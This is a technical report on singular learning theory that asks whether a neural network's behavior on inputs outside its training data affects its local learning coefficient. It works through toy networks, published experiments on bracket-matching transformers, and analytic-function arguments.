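# Does a network's behavior on inputs outside its training data count toward its learning coefficient?

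## What does the learning coefficient measure, and why ask about inputs it never sees?

The learning coefficient measures how tightly training data constrain a model's parameters near a good solution. Where it is small, a comparatively large region of parameters fits the data almost as well as the best ones. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings make the same predictions. The theory links the coefficient to which of several equally accurate solutions Bayesian learning favors.

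Networks that fit the same training data can behave very differently on other inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Half of the million training strings were properly nested, like `(()())`, and labeled true. The other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets and were labeled false. A network could fit these labels either by checking that the totals match or by checking that the brackets nest. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested strings such as `))((`, where the totals match but the order is wrong. Most networks fell into two groups, one labeling nearly all of these strings true and the other labeling most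 of them false. A small third group based its answers on the first bracket alone.

Suppose we take one network from each of the two main groups and idealize them slightly, so that they agree on every string training could have produced. They still give opposite answers on `))((`. This disagreement might show up in the learning coefficient if checking the nesting constrains the weights more than counting does. It might also have no effect on the coefficient, because no training example tested it. Or a network's answer on `))((` may follow from how it handles the strings it did train on.

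The same puzzle arises for goals. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, recounts the standard example of an agent trained on video-game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agent learned to move right, and it kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Reaching the coin was the intended goal and moving right was a proxy goal. Both goals lead to the same behavior on training inputs but different behavior on some others. If learning favors whatever is simplest, and the learning coefficient is the right measure of simplicity, then it matters whether the coefficient differs between such goals.

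### Parameters, data and loss

A network's parameters are a list w of d real numbers. Training inputs x come from a distribution q(x), whose support is the set of inputs it can produce. In the bracket experiment, the string `))((` lies outside the support, so what a network does with it is off-distribution behavior.

For each input x, the network with parameters w assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each possible output y. Its population loss L(w) is the average of −log p(y | x, w) over the training distribution. The population loss gap K(w) is the amount by which L(w) exceeds the loss of the best parameters, so K is zero at the best solutions and positive everywhere else. When the network is able to match the true relation between inputs and outputs exactly, the gap takes the form

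K(w) = ∫ q(x) · KL( q(y | x) ‖ p(y | x, w) ) dx,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, set up the model of an input–output pair as p(y | x, w) q(x). The network makes no attempt to predict the inputs themselves, so q(x) cancels inside the logarithm and survives only as the weight each input carries in the average. For a network that outputs a single number f_w(x), with Gaussian noise of variance one around the true value f₀(x), K reduces to half the average squared error:

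K(w) = ½ E[ (f_w(x) − f₀(x))² ].

Bayesian learning also needs a prior φ(w), a probability density over parameters before any data arrive. After n training examples with average loss L_n(w), the posterior density at w is proportional to φ(w) · exp(−n L_n(w)). Parameters that fit badly lose posterior density exponentially as n grows.

### Volume near a solution

Fix a local minimum w\* of the loss and a small ball around it in which no parameter does better. Let V(ε) be the volume of the parameters in that ball whose loss exceeds the loss at w\* by less than ε. At a best solution this is the condition K(w) < ε. As ε goes to zero, the volume shrinks according to the law

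V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, or LLC, of w\*. The integer m is its multiplicity, which is 1 in the simplest cases, and c is a constant. Lau and colleagues adapted this definition from Watanabe's coefficient for a whole model, which uses the volume over the entire parameter space. Hironaka's theorem on resolving singularities implies that λ exists and is a rational number. The proof requires K to be analytic, meaning that it equals its own power series near each point.

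When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance requires λ extra bits. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) likewise interpret the coefficient as the additional information needed to locate a parameter that is twice as good.

Three small losses show how the exponent behaves.

If K = w² with w between −1 and 1, then K < ε means |w| < ε^(1/2). This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. Halving ε shrinks the interval by a factor of √2, or half a bit.

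If K = w⁴, the condition becomes |w| < ε^(1/4). This interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. The valley floor is flatter, and many more parameters are nearly optimal.

If K = (ab)² with a and b each between −1 and 1, the optimal parameters form a cross where a or b is zero. The region K < ε is the same as |ab| < δ with δ = ε^(1/2). Its area is 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)), which for small ε is about 2 · ε^(1/2) · (−log ε). The exponent at the crossing point is therefore 1/2, the same as for a single parameter, and the factor of −log ε makes the multiplicity 2.

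The table gives the share of the parameter space where each loss is within the tolerance. The last row shows an ordinary two-parameter bowl for comparison.

| Loss gap K | λ | m | Share with K < 10⁻⁴ | Share with K < 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| (ab)² | 1/2 | 2 | 0.056 | 0.0010 |
| a² + b² | 1 | 1 | 0.000079 | 0.0000000079 |

If the loss is a product of powers, K = u₁^(2k₁) · … · u_d^(2k_d), then λ is the smallest of the numbers 1/(2k_j), and m is the number of coordinates that give this smallest value. This is a special case of the general rule in Lau and colleagues. Other losses need a change of coordinates first, and the formula then includes a correction for how the change stretches volume.

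Multiplying a loss by 100 changes c but not λ. Lau and colleagues prove that no smooth, invertible change of coordinates near w\* alters λ either, because such a change can stretch volumes only by bounded factors, which affect only c. Curvature, which older measures of "flat minima" relied on, does not affect λ as long as it is not zero.

In a regular model, different parameter values always give different predictions, and the loss curves upward in every direction around its single best point. The region K < ε is then an ellipsoid with d axes, one per parameter, each of length proportional to ε^(1/2). Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2.

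Neural networks break both conditions. Many parameter settings compute the same function, so the best solutions form curves and surfaces along which the loss is constant. Levine gives the example of a weight matrix with a column of zeros, where the matching row of the matrix before it can take any value without affecting the output. Such a direction adds nothing to the exponent, and a direction along which the loss grows like a fourth power adds a quarter, compared with a half for a regular parameter. λ is therefore below d/2, sometimes far below. Few exact values are known. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists results for deep linear networks (networks with no nonlinearity) and for certain three-layer networks, and adds an upper bound for three-layer networks with analytic activation functions. For anything larger, researchers estimate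 λ by sampling parameters around a trained solution.

### From volume to posterior odds

The LLC matters for learning because it controls how much posterior weight a region of parameters has. The free energy F_n of a region is the negative logarithm of that weight, leaving out a normalizing constant that all regions share, so a region with lower free energy has more weight.

A rough argument gives its size. After n examples the posterior multiplies the prior by about exp(−nK), compared with the best parameters. A parameter therefore keeps an appreciable weight only while K is below about 1/n. The weight near w\* is then roughly exp(−n L_n(w\*)) times V(1/n), and the volume law puts V(1/n) at about c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1). Taking the negative logarithm yields

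F_n = n L_n(w\*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded.

The one-parameter cases confirm the exponent. The integral of exp(−n w²) is close to (π/n)^(1/2) for large n, and the integral of exp(−n w⁴) is close to 1.81 · n^(−1/4).

Watanabe proved the formula under conditions that hold whenever the network can represent the truth exactly. For the local version, Lau and colleagues also require that no equally good parameter in the ball have a smaller coefficient than w\*. In Watanabe's theory, the Bayesian predictor's expected error on new draws from the training distribution is also about λ/n in the realizable case. This result covers only that distribution, so it gives no guarantee about `))((`.

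Now take two solutions A and B with the same training loss. The n L_n terms cancel, and the ratio of their posterior weights is the exponential of the difference in free energy:

weight of A / weight of B ≈ C · n^(λ_B − λ_A),

with an additional power of log n if the multiplicities differ. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, state this as a principle of internal model selection: among solutions of equal loss, the posterior favors the one with the lower LLC. With a million training examples, as in the bracket experiment, a gap of 1/2 in λ is worth a factor of 1,000, and a gap of 1 is worth a factor of a million.

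Fit still dominates whenever it differs. If B's loss is worse by just 0.001 per example, a million examples multiply A's advantage by e^1000, and B would need a coefficient lower by more than 72 to make up for it. Even equal population loss doesn't guarantee that the fit terms cancel. Two networks that make different predictions on the support can have the same average loss, but their total losses on a finite sample will typically differ by an amount of order √n, which is much larger than log n. Networks that agree on every input in the support, as the two bracket networks do, have the same loss on every training example, so they are the clean case for comparing coefficients.

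The factor C in the odds does not grow with n, but it need not be close to 1. It includes the prior density and the width of each region, and in a network with millions of parameters it could outweigh a small gap in λ at any realistic n. Another limitation is that the formula describes Bayesian learning, while practitioners train networks by gradient descent. Levine treats the relationship between the two as a central open question, and Wang and Murfet describe the correspondence as a hypothesis with some supporting evidence.

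### One parameter point, one input distribution

The learning coefficient is defined for a point in parameter space, not for a function or a goal, so two networks that compute the same function can have different learning coefficients. Consider a toy network with two parameters and output f(x) = a · b² · x, trained on data whose true answer is always zero. If inputs are scaled so that the average of x² is 2, the loss gap is K = a²b⁴. The point a = 0, b = 1 is a perfect solution, and K behaves like a² near it, so λ = 1/2. The point a = 1, b = 0 is also a perfect solution, but K behaves like b⁴ near it, so λ = 1/4. Both networks output zero on every input, whether or not it appears in the training data. Yet the posterior puts more probability near the second point than near the first, by a factor that grows as n^(1/4) with the number of training examples n. Ignoring constants, that factor is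 about 32 at a million examples.

Furman and Lau distinguish a whole model's learning coefficient from the local learning coefficients (LLCs) of individual solutions. The model's coefficient is the minimum LLC over all the best solutions, so any particular solution may have a higher LLC.

The learning coefficient depends as much on the architecture as on the point in parameter space. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-parameter model, f(x, w) = w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x), in which f₁ is a simple function such as the identity and f₂ is a random lookup table. If the lookup table is the true function, the solution w = 0 has λ = 1/16. If the identity is the true function, the solution w = 1 has λ = 1/2. The function that takes longer to describe has the lower coefficient, purely because of how w enters the model. They concede that the example is contrived and conjecture that real networks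 behave more sensibly.

The learning coefficient λ depends on the input distribution through K. Suppose a network computes a·x₁ + b·x₂, and the true function is given by some choice of a and b. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently in training, both parameters matter, the model is regular and λ = 1. If every training input has x₂ = x₁, the loss depends only on the sum a + b, so the optimal parameters form a line and λ drops to 1/2. Neither the architecture nor the true function has changed, and the parameters that were optimal before are still optimal. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) notes that for regular models the leading complexity term does not depend on the data distribution. That is right as long as the model stays regular, but in this example changing the inputs makes it singular.

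Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) use this dependence to compare attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They hold a trained network's weights fixed, replace the training distribution with another, such as computer code instead of mixed text, and measure the coefficient again. Two heads had nearly identical values on the full mix but clearly different ones on code. The definition requires the weights to still be a local minimum of the loss under the new distribution. A network that makes errors on inputs it never trained on will often not meet this requirement, because nearby weights may do better on them, and then the volume law no longer applies.

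Wang and Murfet applied the idea to the bracket task by adding training strings that are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings. The estimated coefficient rose for networks that check nesting and barely changed for networks that count. The string `))((` had probability zero before and after the change, so neither network's answer to it ever contributed to K.

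## Does behavior that training never exercises add to the coefficient?

Behavior that training never exercises does not add to the coefficient, at least not directly. A network's answer on an input outside the training data, such as `))((`, never enters the loss gap K(w), so it cannot change the volume of parameters where K is small. Such behavior can still be improbable under the prior, and keeping it from affecting the training outputs can raise the coefficient. The small networks below are illustrations made for this report, not published examples, and following them requires only the definitions of K and V(ε).

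### Free directions add nothing

Suppose the parameters split into two groups, w = (u, v), and v affects the output only on inputs outside the support of the training distribution.

1. On every training input, the network gives the same output probabilities whatever v is.
2. K is an average over training inputs, so it depends on u alone. Any change of v is a free direction.
3. The region K < ε therefore pairs every u that fits to within ε with every v the prior allows. Its volume is V_u(ε) · R, where V_u(ε) is the volume of the acceptable u and R is the volume of the range of v.
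4. R does not depend on ε. It changes the constant c in the volume law and leaves the exponent λ and the multiplicity m as they were.

A simple example is a model with two parameters and output f(x) = u·x₁ + v·x₂. Training covers only inputs with x₂ = 0, where the true output is u₀·x₁. If the average of x₁² is 2, then K = (u − u₀)². Let u and v each range from −1 to 1. The region K < ε is a strip of width 2ε^(1/2) and height 2, so λ = 1/2 at every value of v. Two networks with u = u₀, one that ignores x₂ (v = 0) and one that responds to it (v = 0.9), therefore have the same coefficient. They also have the same loss on every possible training set, because L_n does not depend on v. If the prior treats u and v as independent, the posterior for v equals its prior for every n.

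A free direction can combine several weights. In the earlier example, where every training input had x₂ = x₁, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount did not change the training outputs. Such changes could give the network any output on an input with x₂ ≠ x₁.

In the interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, Murfet tells Filan that if the loss near its minimum is a sum of eight squares in ten variables, the other two directions don't affect the loss and λ = 8/2. His note *Simple versus short* says that a parameter whose variation never changes the prediction lowers λ by 1/2. This must mean the prediction on training inputs, since K depends only on those. A parameter can therefore lower λ in this way and still determine everything the network does on an input outside the training data, such as `))((`.

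In *Programs as Singularities*, Murfet and Troiani (2025) apply the theory to computer programs. They use Turing machines, idealized computers that follow a table of instructions, and give each table entry some probability of being misread. These probabilities are the parameters, so every machine is a point in a continuous space and has its own λ. A machine is a solution if it gives the right answer on every input in the support. Two machines can therefore both be solutions even if they disagree on all other inputs.

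Murfet and Troiani consider a machine that sorts its inputs into two classes and runs separate code for each. Misreading the code for one class never changes the answer on inputs from the other. They use this fact to describe how the two branches appear in the geometry when both are in use. It also means that if all training inputs belong to one class, varying the entries of the unused branch leaves every training output correct.

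These entries are not quite free in the sense of the four steps above, because K stays at zero as they vary only while the sorting code is exact. An error in that code could send a training input down the unused branch, and the entries there would then affect K. We can still bound λ. Suppose K is zero along a smooth surface of solutions through w\*, and let r be the number of independent directions that lead off the surface. K has its minimum on the surface, so near the surface it grows no faster than a constant times the squared distance. The region K < ε then contains every point within a distance of order ε^(1/2) of the surface. The volume of those points is of order ε^(r/2), so λ is at most r/2.

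The argument covers only changes that don't affect the training outputs. A transformer uses the same weights to process `))((` and `(())`, so many changes to its output on one string would also change its output on the other. How much a real network's behavior outside the training data can vary without affecting the training outputs is an empirical question.

### Weights in use and constraints from data

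λ reflects only the constraints that the data impose on the weights. A special response to unseen inputs may rely on weights that the data do not constrain, so a network with such a response need not have a higher λ.

In the two-parameter network, the response to x₂ depends only on v, which no training example constrains. We could make this response much more complicated by replacing v·x₂ with x₂·h(x₂), where h is the output of a subnetwork with a thousand weights. The new term is zero whenever x₂ = 0, whatever those weights are, so K is still (u − u₀)² and λ is still 1/2.

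Furman and Lau describe λ as setting the rate at which more data rule out parameters that no longer fit. No training input uses any of h's thousand weights, so the data cannot rule out any of their values.

The two meanings also differ for weights that the network uses in training. *Simple versus short* shows that a used parameter can add less than 1/2. Its example is a program that still gives the right answer after misreading one symbol of its code up to s times in a run. If only that symbol varies, λ is at most 1/(s + 2). Murfet and Troiani's later theorem, applied to a single entry, gives the tighter bound 1/(2(s + 1)). With s = 1, the bounds are 1/3 and 1/4.

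Murfet and Troiani work through a machine that accepts a string of A's and B's if it contains an A. Its instruction table has 30 possible single-entry errors, and on the six strings of length one or two, 24 of these never change the output when they occur alone. Some are in instructions that the machine never reaches, such as what to do when it has already accepted and is reading a blank. Others are in instructions that it executes, but they don't affect the answer. With the other six entries held fixed, the theorem limits λ for these 24 directions to at most 6, compared with 12 for 24 ordinary parameters. The entries for situations the machine never reaches are the closest published analogue of a dormant unit in a neural network.

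A branch of code that never runs in training adds to a program's description length, the number of bits it takes to write the program down, but it doesn't raise λ. In Murfet and Troiani's setup, every machine has a table of the same size, and λ is lower when the data constrain less of it.

The free-direction argument assumes that the network already fits the training data and has weights left over. If the training task requires every hidden unit, a network cannot devote one of them to unseen inputs without fitting the training data worse, and at large n the worse fit outweighs any likely difference in λ.

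### What one particular behavior costs under the prior

In the two-parameter network, training doesn't change the prior distribution of v. If v is uniform between −1 and 1, the chance that it lies within δ of a chosen value v₀ inside the range is δ. A specific response to x₂ is therefore improbable when δ is small, even though λ is the same at every v.

Restricting v to within 0.01 of v₀ adds log(1/0.01), about 4.6, to the free energy. The constraint that the data place on u adds ½ log n, which is about 6.9 at a million examples. For a single parameter the two contributions are comparable, and they are equal when δ = n^(−1/2). If an unseen behavior depends on ten independent parameters, each restricted to 1 percent of its range, its prior probability is about 10^(−20) and it adds 46 to the free energy. At a million examples, a gap of about 3.3 in λ would add the same amount. The contribution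 of the λ gap grows with log n, while that of the unseen behavior stays at 46.

Specifying v to a given precision takes the same number of bits whatever its value, because intervals of equal width around v = 0 and v = 0.9 have the same probability. A particular response is improbable only compared with all the alternatives together. A less specific description takes fewer bits. For example, "the output rises with x₂" takes one bit, because half of the prior range has v > 0.

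*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) defines a quantity that does count behavior on unseen inputs, for networks that give a probability for a yes/no label. For a network w\* and a tolerance ε, C(w\*, ε) is the number of bits needed to single out the set of parameters whose log-probabilities match those of w\* to within ε on every possible input. This equals −log₂ of the set's share of the prior volume. V(ε), by contrast, is the volume of parameters that fit the training data well on average, whatever they do elsewhere. In the two-parameter example, Bushnaq's set restricts both u and v, while K < ε restricts only u.

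Bushnaq proves that a Bayesian learner's total expected error over N inputs is at most

C(w\*, ε) + Nε + the total error of w\* itself,

for any choice of w\* and ε. The inputs can come from anywhere and need not follow a fixed distribution. A learner that has seen only x₂ = 0 and then starts to meet other inputs has to learn v at that point. The bits for v are already part of C, so the bound covers the extra mistakes. The λ/n formula for error on the training distribution has no such term.

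When w\* fits the training data exactly, the definitions imply that C is at least −log₂ V(ε), the corresponding number of bits for fitting the training data. Any network that matches w\* to within ε on all inputs also has a training loss gap of at most ε, so the set that defines C is part of the set that defines V(ε) and has no larger a share of the prior. Bushnaq guesses instead that C will tend to be smaller than −log₂ V(ε).

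These constant terms can matter in practice. In the interview with Filan, Murfet says that the contribution of the prior was "not insignificant" at the sample sizes his group used in experiments on a toy model. Murfet and Troiani expect the lower-order terms of the free energy to play a significant role for programs, and they call the emphasis on λ only a starting point. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) treats the volume itself, not just the exponent, as the quantity of interest.

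In the two-parameter network, plain gradient descent leaves the free parameter v at its initial value, because the gradient of the training loss with respect to v is the average of the error times x₂, and x₂ is always zero in the training data. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, moves v toward zero. Murfet speculates in the interview that differences in initialization would enter the Bayesian account through the constant term in the free energy, where the prior also appears.

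The bracket experiment gives some indication of how free real networks are. Suppose each unseen string like `))((` had its own free parameter, which set the answer to true or false with equal probability. A network would then give the same answer on twenty such strings about once in 500,000 tries. Most of Li and colleagues' networks answered true on nearly all such strings or false on nearly all of them. Separate parameters cannot explain that. A single free parameter that controlled the answer on all such strings could, and so could a rule that the network already applies to its training strings.

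### Keeping spare machinery quiet on training inputs

A network's response to unseen inputs adds nothing to the learning coefficient only if it doesn't affect the network's outputs on the training data. Whether this requires an additional constraint depends on how the network switches the response off.

Consider a ReLU unit, a common type of hidden unit that outputs zero whenever its input is negative. Let the network compute

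f(x) = u·x + c·max(0, x − t).

Training inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the true output is x. If t = 2, the unit outputs zero on every training input, so it is dormant. The network then fits perfectly with u = 1 and any c. At x = 3 it outputs 3 + c, which is 13 if c = 10, while a network without the unit would output 3.

The unit is dormant whenever t is greater than 1, so a unit with t = 2 stays dormant if t moves a little in either direction. Both t and c are free directions, and λ = 1/2, the same as for the network u·x alone. If the prior for t is uniform between 0 and 4, the condition t > 1 removes a quarter of the range. This multiplies the volume by 3/4, a loss of about 0.4 bits, and the factor does not depend on ε.

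The factor compounds across units, so a hundred dormant units of this kind reduce the prior probability by about 42 bits, equivalent to a gap of about 2.1 in λ at a million examples. In a network with many input features, the share of weight settings that leave a unit off on every training input could be much smaller than 3/4, but it would still be a constant, so λ would not change.

Setting c to zero also removes the unit's contribution. Suppose t = 1/2, so that the unit is active on half of the training inputs. A perfect fit now requires both u = 1 and c = 0, because any other c would bend the output above x = 1/2. The data constrain two parameters, so λ = 1. For large n, and ignoring constants, the posterior puts more weight on the dormant solutions than on the solutions with an active unit and c = 0, by a factor of order n^(1/2). Yet the solutions with c = 0 continue the line f(x) = x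 to all inputs, while most of the dormant ones depart from it somewhere above x = 1.

The dormancy is exact only if no training input exceeds t. If inputs above t were rare, they would still contribute to K and constrain c somewhat.

Many networks use smooth activation functions, which never reach exactly zero. Let z be a feature of the input that is 0 throughout training and 1 on some unseen inputs, and let the network compute f = u·x + v·g(z). The gate g is a smooth S-shaped function that equals 0.000045 at z = 0 and 0.999955 at z = 1. If x averages 0 in training, x² averages 2 and the true output is u₀·x, then

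K = (u − u₀)² + ½ · g(0)² · v² ≈ (u − u₀)² + 10⁻⁹ · v².

Strictly speaking, the best solution must have v = 0, and its coefficient is 1. But a network with v = 1 has a loss only 10⁻⁹ higher, so with a million examples its posterior density is only about 0.1 percent lower than at v = 0. The data start to constrain v only at around a billion examples.

The volume law shows the same change. While ε is well above 10⁻⁹, every v between −1 and 1 is acceptable and the volume shrinks like ε^(1/2). Below 10⁻⁹ it shrinks like ε. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* writes the exponent at a finite loss tolerance as the slope of log V against the log of the tolerance. For this network the slope is about 1/2 at a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ and 1 at 10⁻¹². The forum post *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues for a vocabulary of Bayesian learning that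 doesn't rely too heavily on the limit of infinite data. For the leaky gate, that limit would be misleading, because the limiting λ is 1 but the network behaves as if λ were 1/2 at any sample size up to hundreds of millions. Murfet and Troiani similarly point out that a slightly wrong program with a small coefficient can dominate the posterior at small and moderate n, but not in the limit.

The network may be able to cancel the leak. Suppose it has an additional constant term b, so that f = u·x + b + v·g(z). On training inputs the leak is the constant v·g(0), and setting b = −v·g(0) removes it exactly. The data constrain only u and the sum b + v·g(0), so λ = 1, the same as without the gated part, when they would constrain u and b. Here v is completely free, so the smooth gate adds nothing at any sample size. The leak would not cancel if it varied across training inputs in a way the other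 weights could not reproduce.

### When training and unseen inputs share weights

So far each unseen response has had its own weights. When the same weights also carry signals from the training inputs, there can be several ways to keep the training outputs correct, and these can have different values of λ.

Let the network have two input features and m outputs, and let it compute

f(x) = B · (a₁x₁ + a₂x₂),

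where B is a vector of m numbers. Training covers only inputs with x₂ = 0, and the correct output is zero every time. With the average of x₁² equal to 2, the loss gap is

K = a₁² · |B|²,

where |B| is the length of B. The loss is zero if a₁ = 0, if B = 0, or both. These conditions switch off the response to x₁ at different points, either where the signal enters or where it leaves.

Near a solution with a₁ = 0 and B nonzero, |B|² is roughly constant, so K behaves like a₁² and λ = 1/2. The vector B and the weight a₂ are free. On an input with x₂ = 1, the network outputs B·a₂, which is nonzero unless a₂ is zero.

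At a solution with B = 0 and a₁ nonzero, the network outputs zero on every input, seen or unseen. Near this solution, K behaves like the sum of the squares of the m entries of B, so λ = m/2. For m = 3 and a million examples, the posterior puts about a million times less weight near it than near the solutions with a₁ = 0, ignoring constants.

Setting the shared output weights to zero thus gives a network that outputs zero on every input, and its coefficient is higher than that of a network that outputs zero only on the training set. This is because the network produces its zero on x₁ in a way that makes the data constrain m numbers instead of one. The zero output on x₂ does not raise the coefficient, since K contains no term for x₂. Other solutions also output zero everywhere but have the lower coefficient.

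| Solution | λ (for m of 2 or more) | Output when x₂ = 1 and x₁ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ = 0, with a₂ and B nonzero | 1/2 | B·a₂, nonzero |
| a₁ = a₂ = 0, B nonzero | 1/2 | zero |
| a₁ = 0, B = 0 | 1/2 | zero |
| B = 0, a₁ nonzero | m/2 | zero |

The solution with a₁ = a₂ = 0 lies in the same valley as the solutions that respond to x₂, and it has the same coefficient because a₂ is a free direction.

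Two sets of solutions cross at the point where a₁ = 0 and B = 0. Counting the constrained directions gives a coefficient of 1/2 on one set and m/2 on the other, but neither value necessarily holds at the crossing. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* describes cases where a formula for ordinary points of the solution set gives a value far from the known coefficient, and concludes that singular points need their own calculation. Here, for a given B, the condition K < ε restricts a₁ to an interval of width 2ε^(1/2)/|B|. Averaging this width over B gives a finite multiple of ε^(1/2) when m is 2 or more, so λ = 1/2. When m = 1, the average diverges slowly and adds the factor of −log ε found earlier for the loss (ab)².

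The learning coefficient λ describes the low-loss volume around a point. Almost all of that volume around the crossing belongs to networks with a nonzero B, so the low coefficient at the crossing does not mean that the posterior favors a network with B = 0.

Few networks in the posterior respond very weakly to x₂. Take m = 3, let B be uniform in a ball of radius 1, and let a₂ be uniform between −1 and 1. The response B·a₂ has length below 0.01 about 1.5 percent of the time under the prior and about 2 percent of the time after many training examples. The probability rises because a wider range of a₁ fits the data when B is small, so the posterior favors smaller B and therefore weaker responses. Training on x₁ thus affects the response to x₂ through the weights they share. But it raises the probability of such a weak response only by a constant factor, which more data of the same kind would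 not increase. In nearly all of that 2 percent, the response is weak because a₂ or B is small within the valley a₁ ≈ 0.

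## When does the computation on training inputs already settle behavior elsewhere?

Moving along the free directions of the previous section can change a network's answers on unseen inputs without changing any training answer. In some networks, however, the outputs on the training inputs determine the outputs elsewhere, so the behavior on new inputs adds nothing to λ. This can happen because the network is a smooth function of its inputs, or because it runs the same computation on every input.

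### Smooth networks and the identity theorem

Polynomials, tanh and GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU that many transformers use) are analytic. Sums, products and compositions of analytic functions are also analytic, so a network built from weighted sums and tanh or GELU units is an analytic function of its inputs.

If two analytic functions on a connected space agree on an open region, the identity theorem implies that they agree everywhere. Their difference is zero on a small ball inside the region, so every coefficient of its power series there is zero. The power series around a point near the edge of the ball is valid slightly beyond the edge, so the difference is zero there as well. Repeating this step along a path reaches any other point.

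Suppose the training support contains a ball of inputs. If K(w) = 0, the network matches the true function on that ball and therefore on every input. A network with a proxy goal and a network with the intended goal can then both have K(w) = 0 only if they behave identically. Any change of weights that preserves every training output also preserves every other output.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues argue in *You Are What You Eat* (2025) that parameters with equally low loss can generalize differently. This can happen only if one of the theorem's conditions fails or the loss is only close to its minimum, both of which are common.

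The theory behind λ also assumes analyticity, but in the weights rather than the inputs. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, for example, assumes that the outputs vary analytically with the weights. A network can meet that condition even if its training inputs are a few isolated points, and the identity theorem then doesn't determine its behavior on other inputs.

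### Why λ is the same for all such distributions

If exact agreement extends everywhere, it should not matter which ball of inputs the training data cover. This holds for λ as well, and a small network shows why. Let

f(x) = a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx),

and let the true output be zero. Expanding tanh in powers of x gives

f(x) = P₁x − (1/3)P₃x³ + (2/15)P₅x⁵ − …,

where P₁ = ab + cd, P₃ = ab³ + cd³, P₅ = ab⁵ + cd⁵, and so on. The output is zero on an interval only if all of these are zero. But the first two are enough, because

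P₅ = (b² + d²)P₃ − b²d²P₁,

and a similar identity gives each later term from the two before it. Algebraists call the set of all combinations h₁P₁ + h₃P₃, where h₁ and h₃ can be any analytic functions of the weights, the ideal generated by P₁ and P₃. Other pairs of functions can generate the same ideal.

The key lemma is that the sum of squares of an ideal's generators has the same λ and multiplicity whichever generators we choose. Lin (2010) gives a short proof in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. If every function in a second list is a combination of functions in the first, with bounded coefficients, then the second sum of squares is at most a constant C times the first. The region where the first sum is below ε therefore lies inside the region where the second is below Cε. Swapping the lists gives the reverse inclusion, and a constant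 factor in ε does not affect λ or the multiplicity. Lin credits the comparison step to Watanabe. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (2026) restates the lemma.

*Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (Aoyagi, 2025) connects the lemma to K. It proves that, for a network whose error is a polynomial in x with coefficients that depend on the weights, K lies between two positive multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients. The multipliers are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of a matrix of averages of powers of x. The smallest eigenvalue is positive because a nonzero polynomial cannot vanish on a whole ball. A different input distribution changes the averages, and so the eigenvalues, but not the coefficients.

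Aoyagi notes in one sentence that the result extends to analytic functions with infinitely many coefficients, because the ideals involved are finitely generated. We fill in the argument below.

1. Near w\*, choose a list of generators g₁, …, g_k that is as short as possible, and write the error as g₁(w)h₁(x, w) + … + g_k(w)h_k(x, w).
2. With squared error, K is then a quadratic form in the g's. Its matrix M holds the averages of the products h_i·h_j over the training inputs.
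3. At w\*, the functions h₁, …, h_k of x are linearly independent. Otherwise one generator would be redundant and the list could be shorter.
4. By the identity theorem, they remain independent when x is restricted to any ball. M is therefore positive definite for every distribution whose support contains a ball.
5. K thus lies between two positive multiples of g₁² + … + g_k², and the g's do not depend on the distribution.

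So any two such distributions give w\* the same λ and multiplicity if the architecture and true function are the same. This conclusion is derived from the lemma, not quoted as a theorem from Lin or Aoyagi, and the sketch assumes bounded inputs.

The tanh network has a solution at a = 1, c = 2, b = d = 0. Where P₁ = 0, d = −ab/c, so P₃ = ab³(1 − a²/c²), which is about ¾b³ near this solution. K therefore behaves like P₁² + b⁶, up to constant factors. The two terms depend on separate variables, so their exponents, 1/2 and 1/6, add to give λ = 2/3. This value is the same whether the training inputs are spread over [−1, 1], over [5, 6], or over both.

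Two training distributions can still give different values of λ when the support of either contains no ball, as in the earlier example with x₂ = x₁, when the network is not analytic in its inputs, or when the true function changes along with the inputs.

### Close agreement does not extend

The identity theorem requires exact agreement, which we cannot establish from a finite dataset. The Chebyshev polynomial T₁₀ has degree 10, stays between −1 and 1 on the interval [−1, 1], and equals 262,087 at x = 2. The polynomial 0.001 · T₁₀ is therefore within 0.001 of zero on that interval but about 262 at x = 2.

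Suppose training inputs are uniform on [−1, 1] and the true output is zero. A network that computes 0.001 · T₁₀, where T₁₀ is the degree-10 Chebyshev polynomial, has a loss gap of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. With a million examples, its posterior density is only about 22 percent lower than that of a network that outputs zero. With a trillion examples, the same is true of a network that computes 0.000001 · T₁₀, even though it outputs about 0.26 at x = 2.

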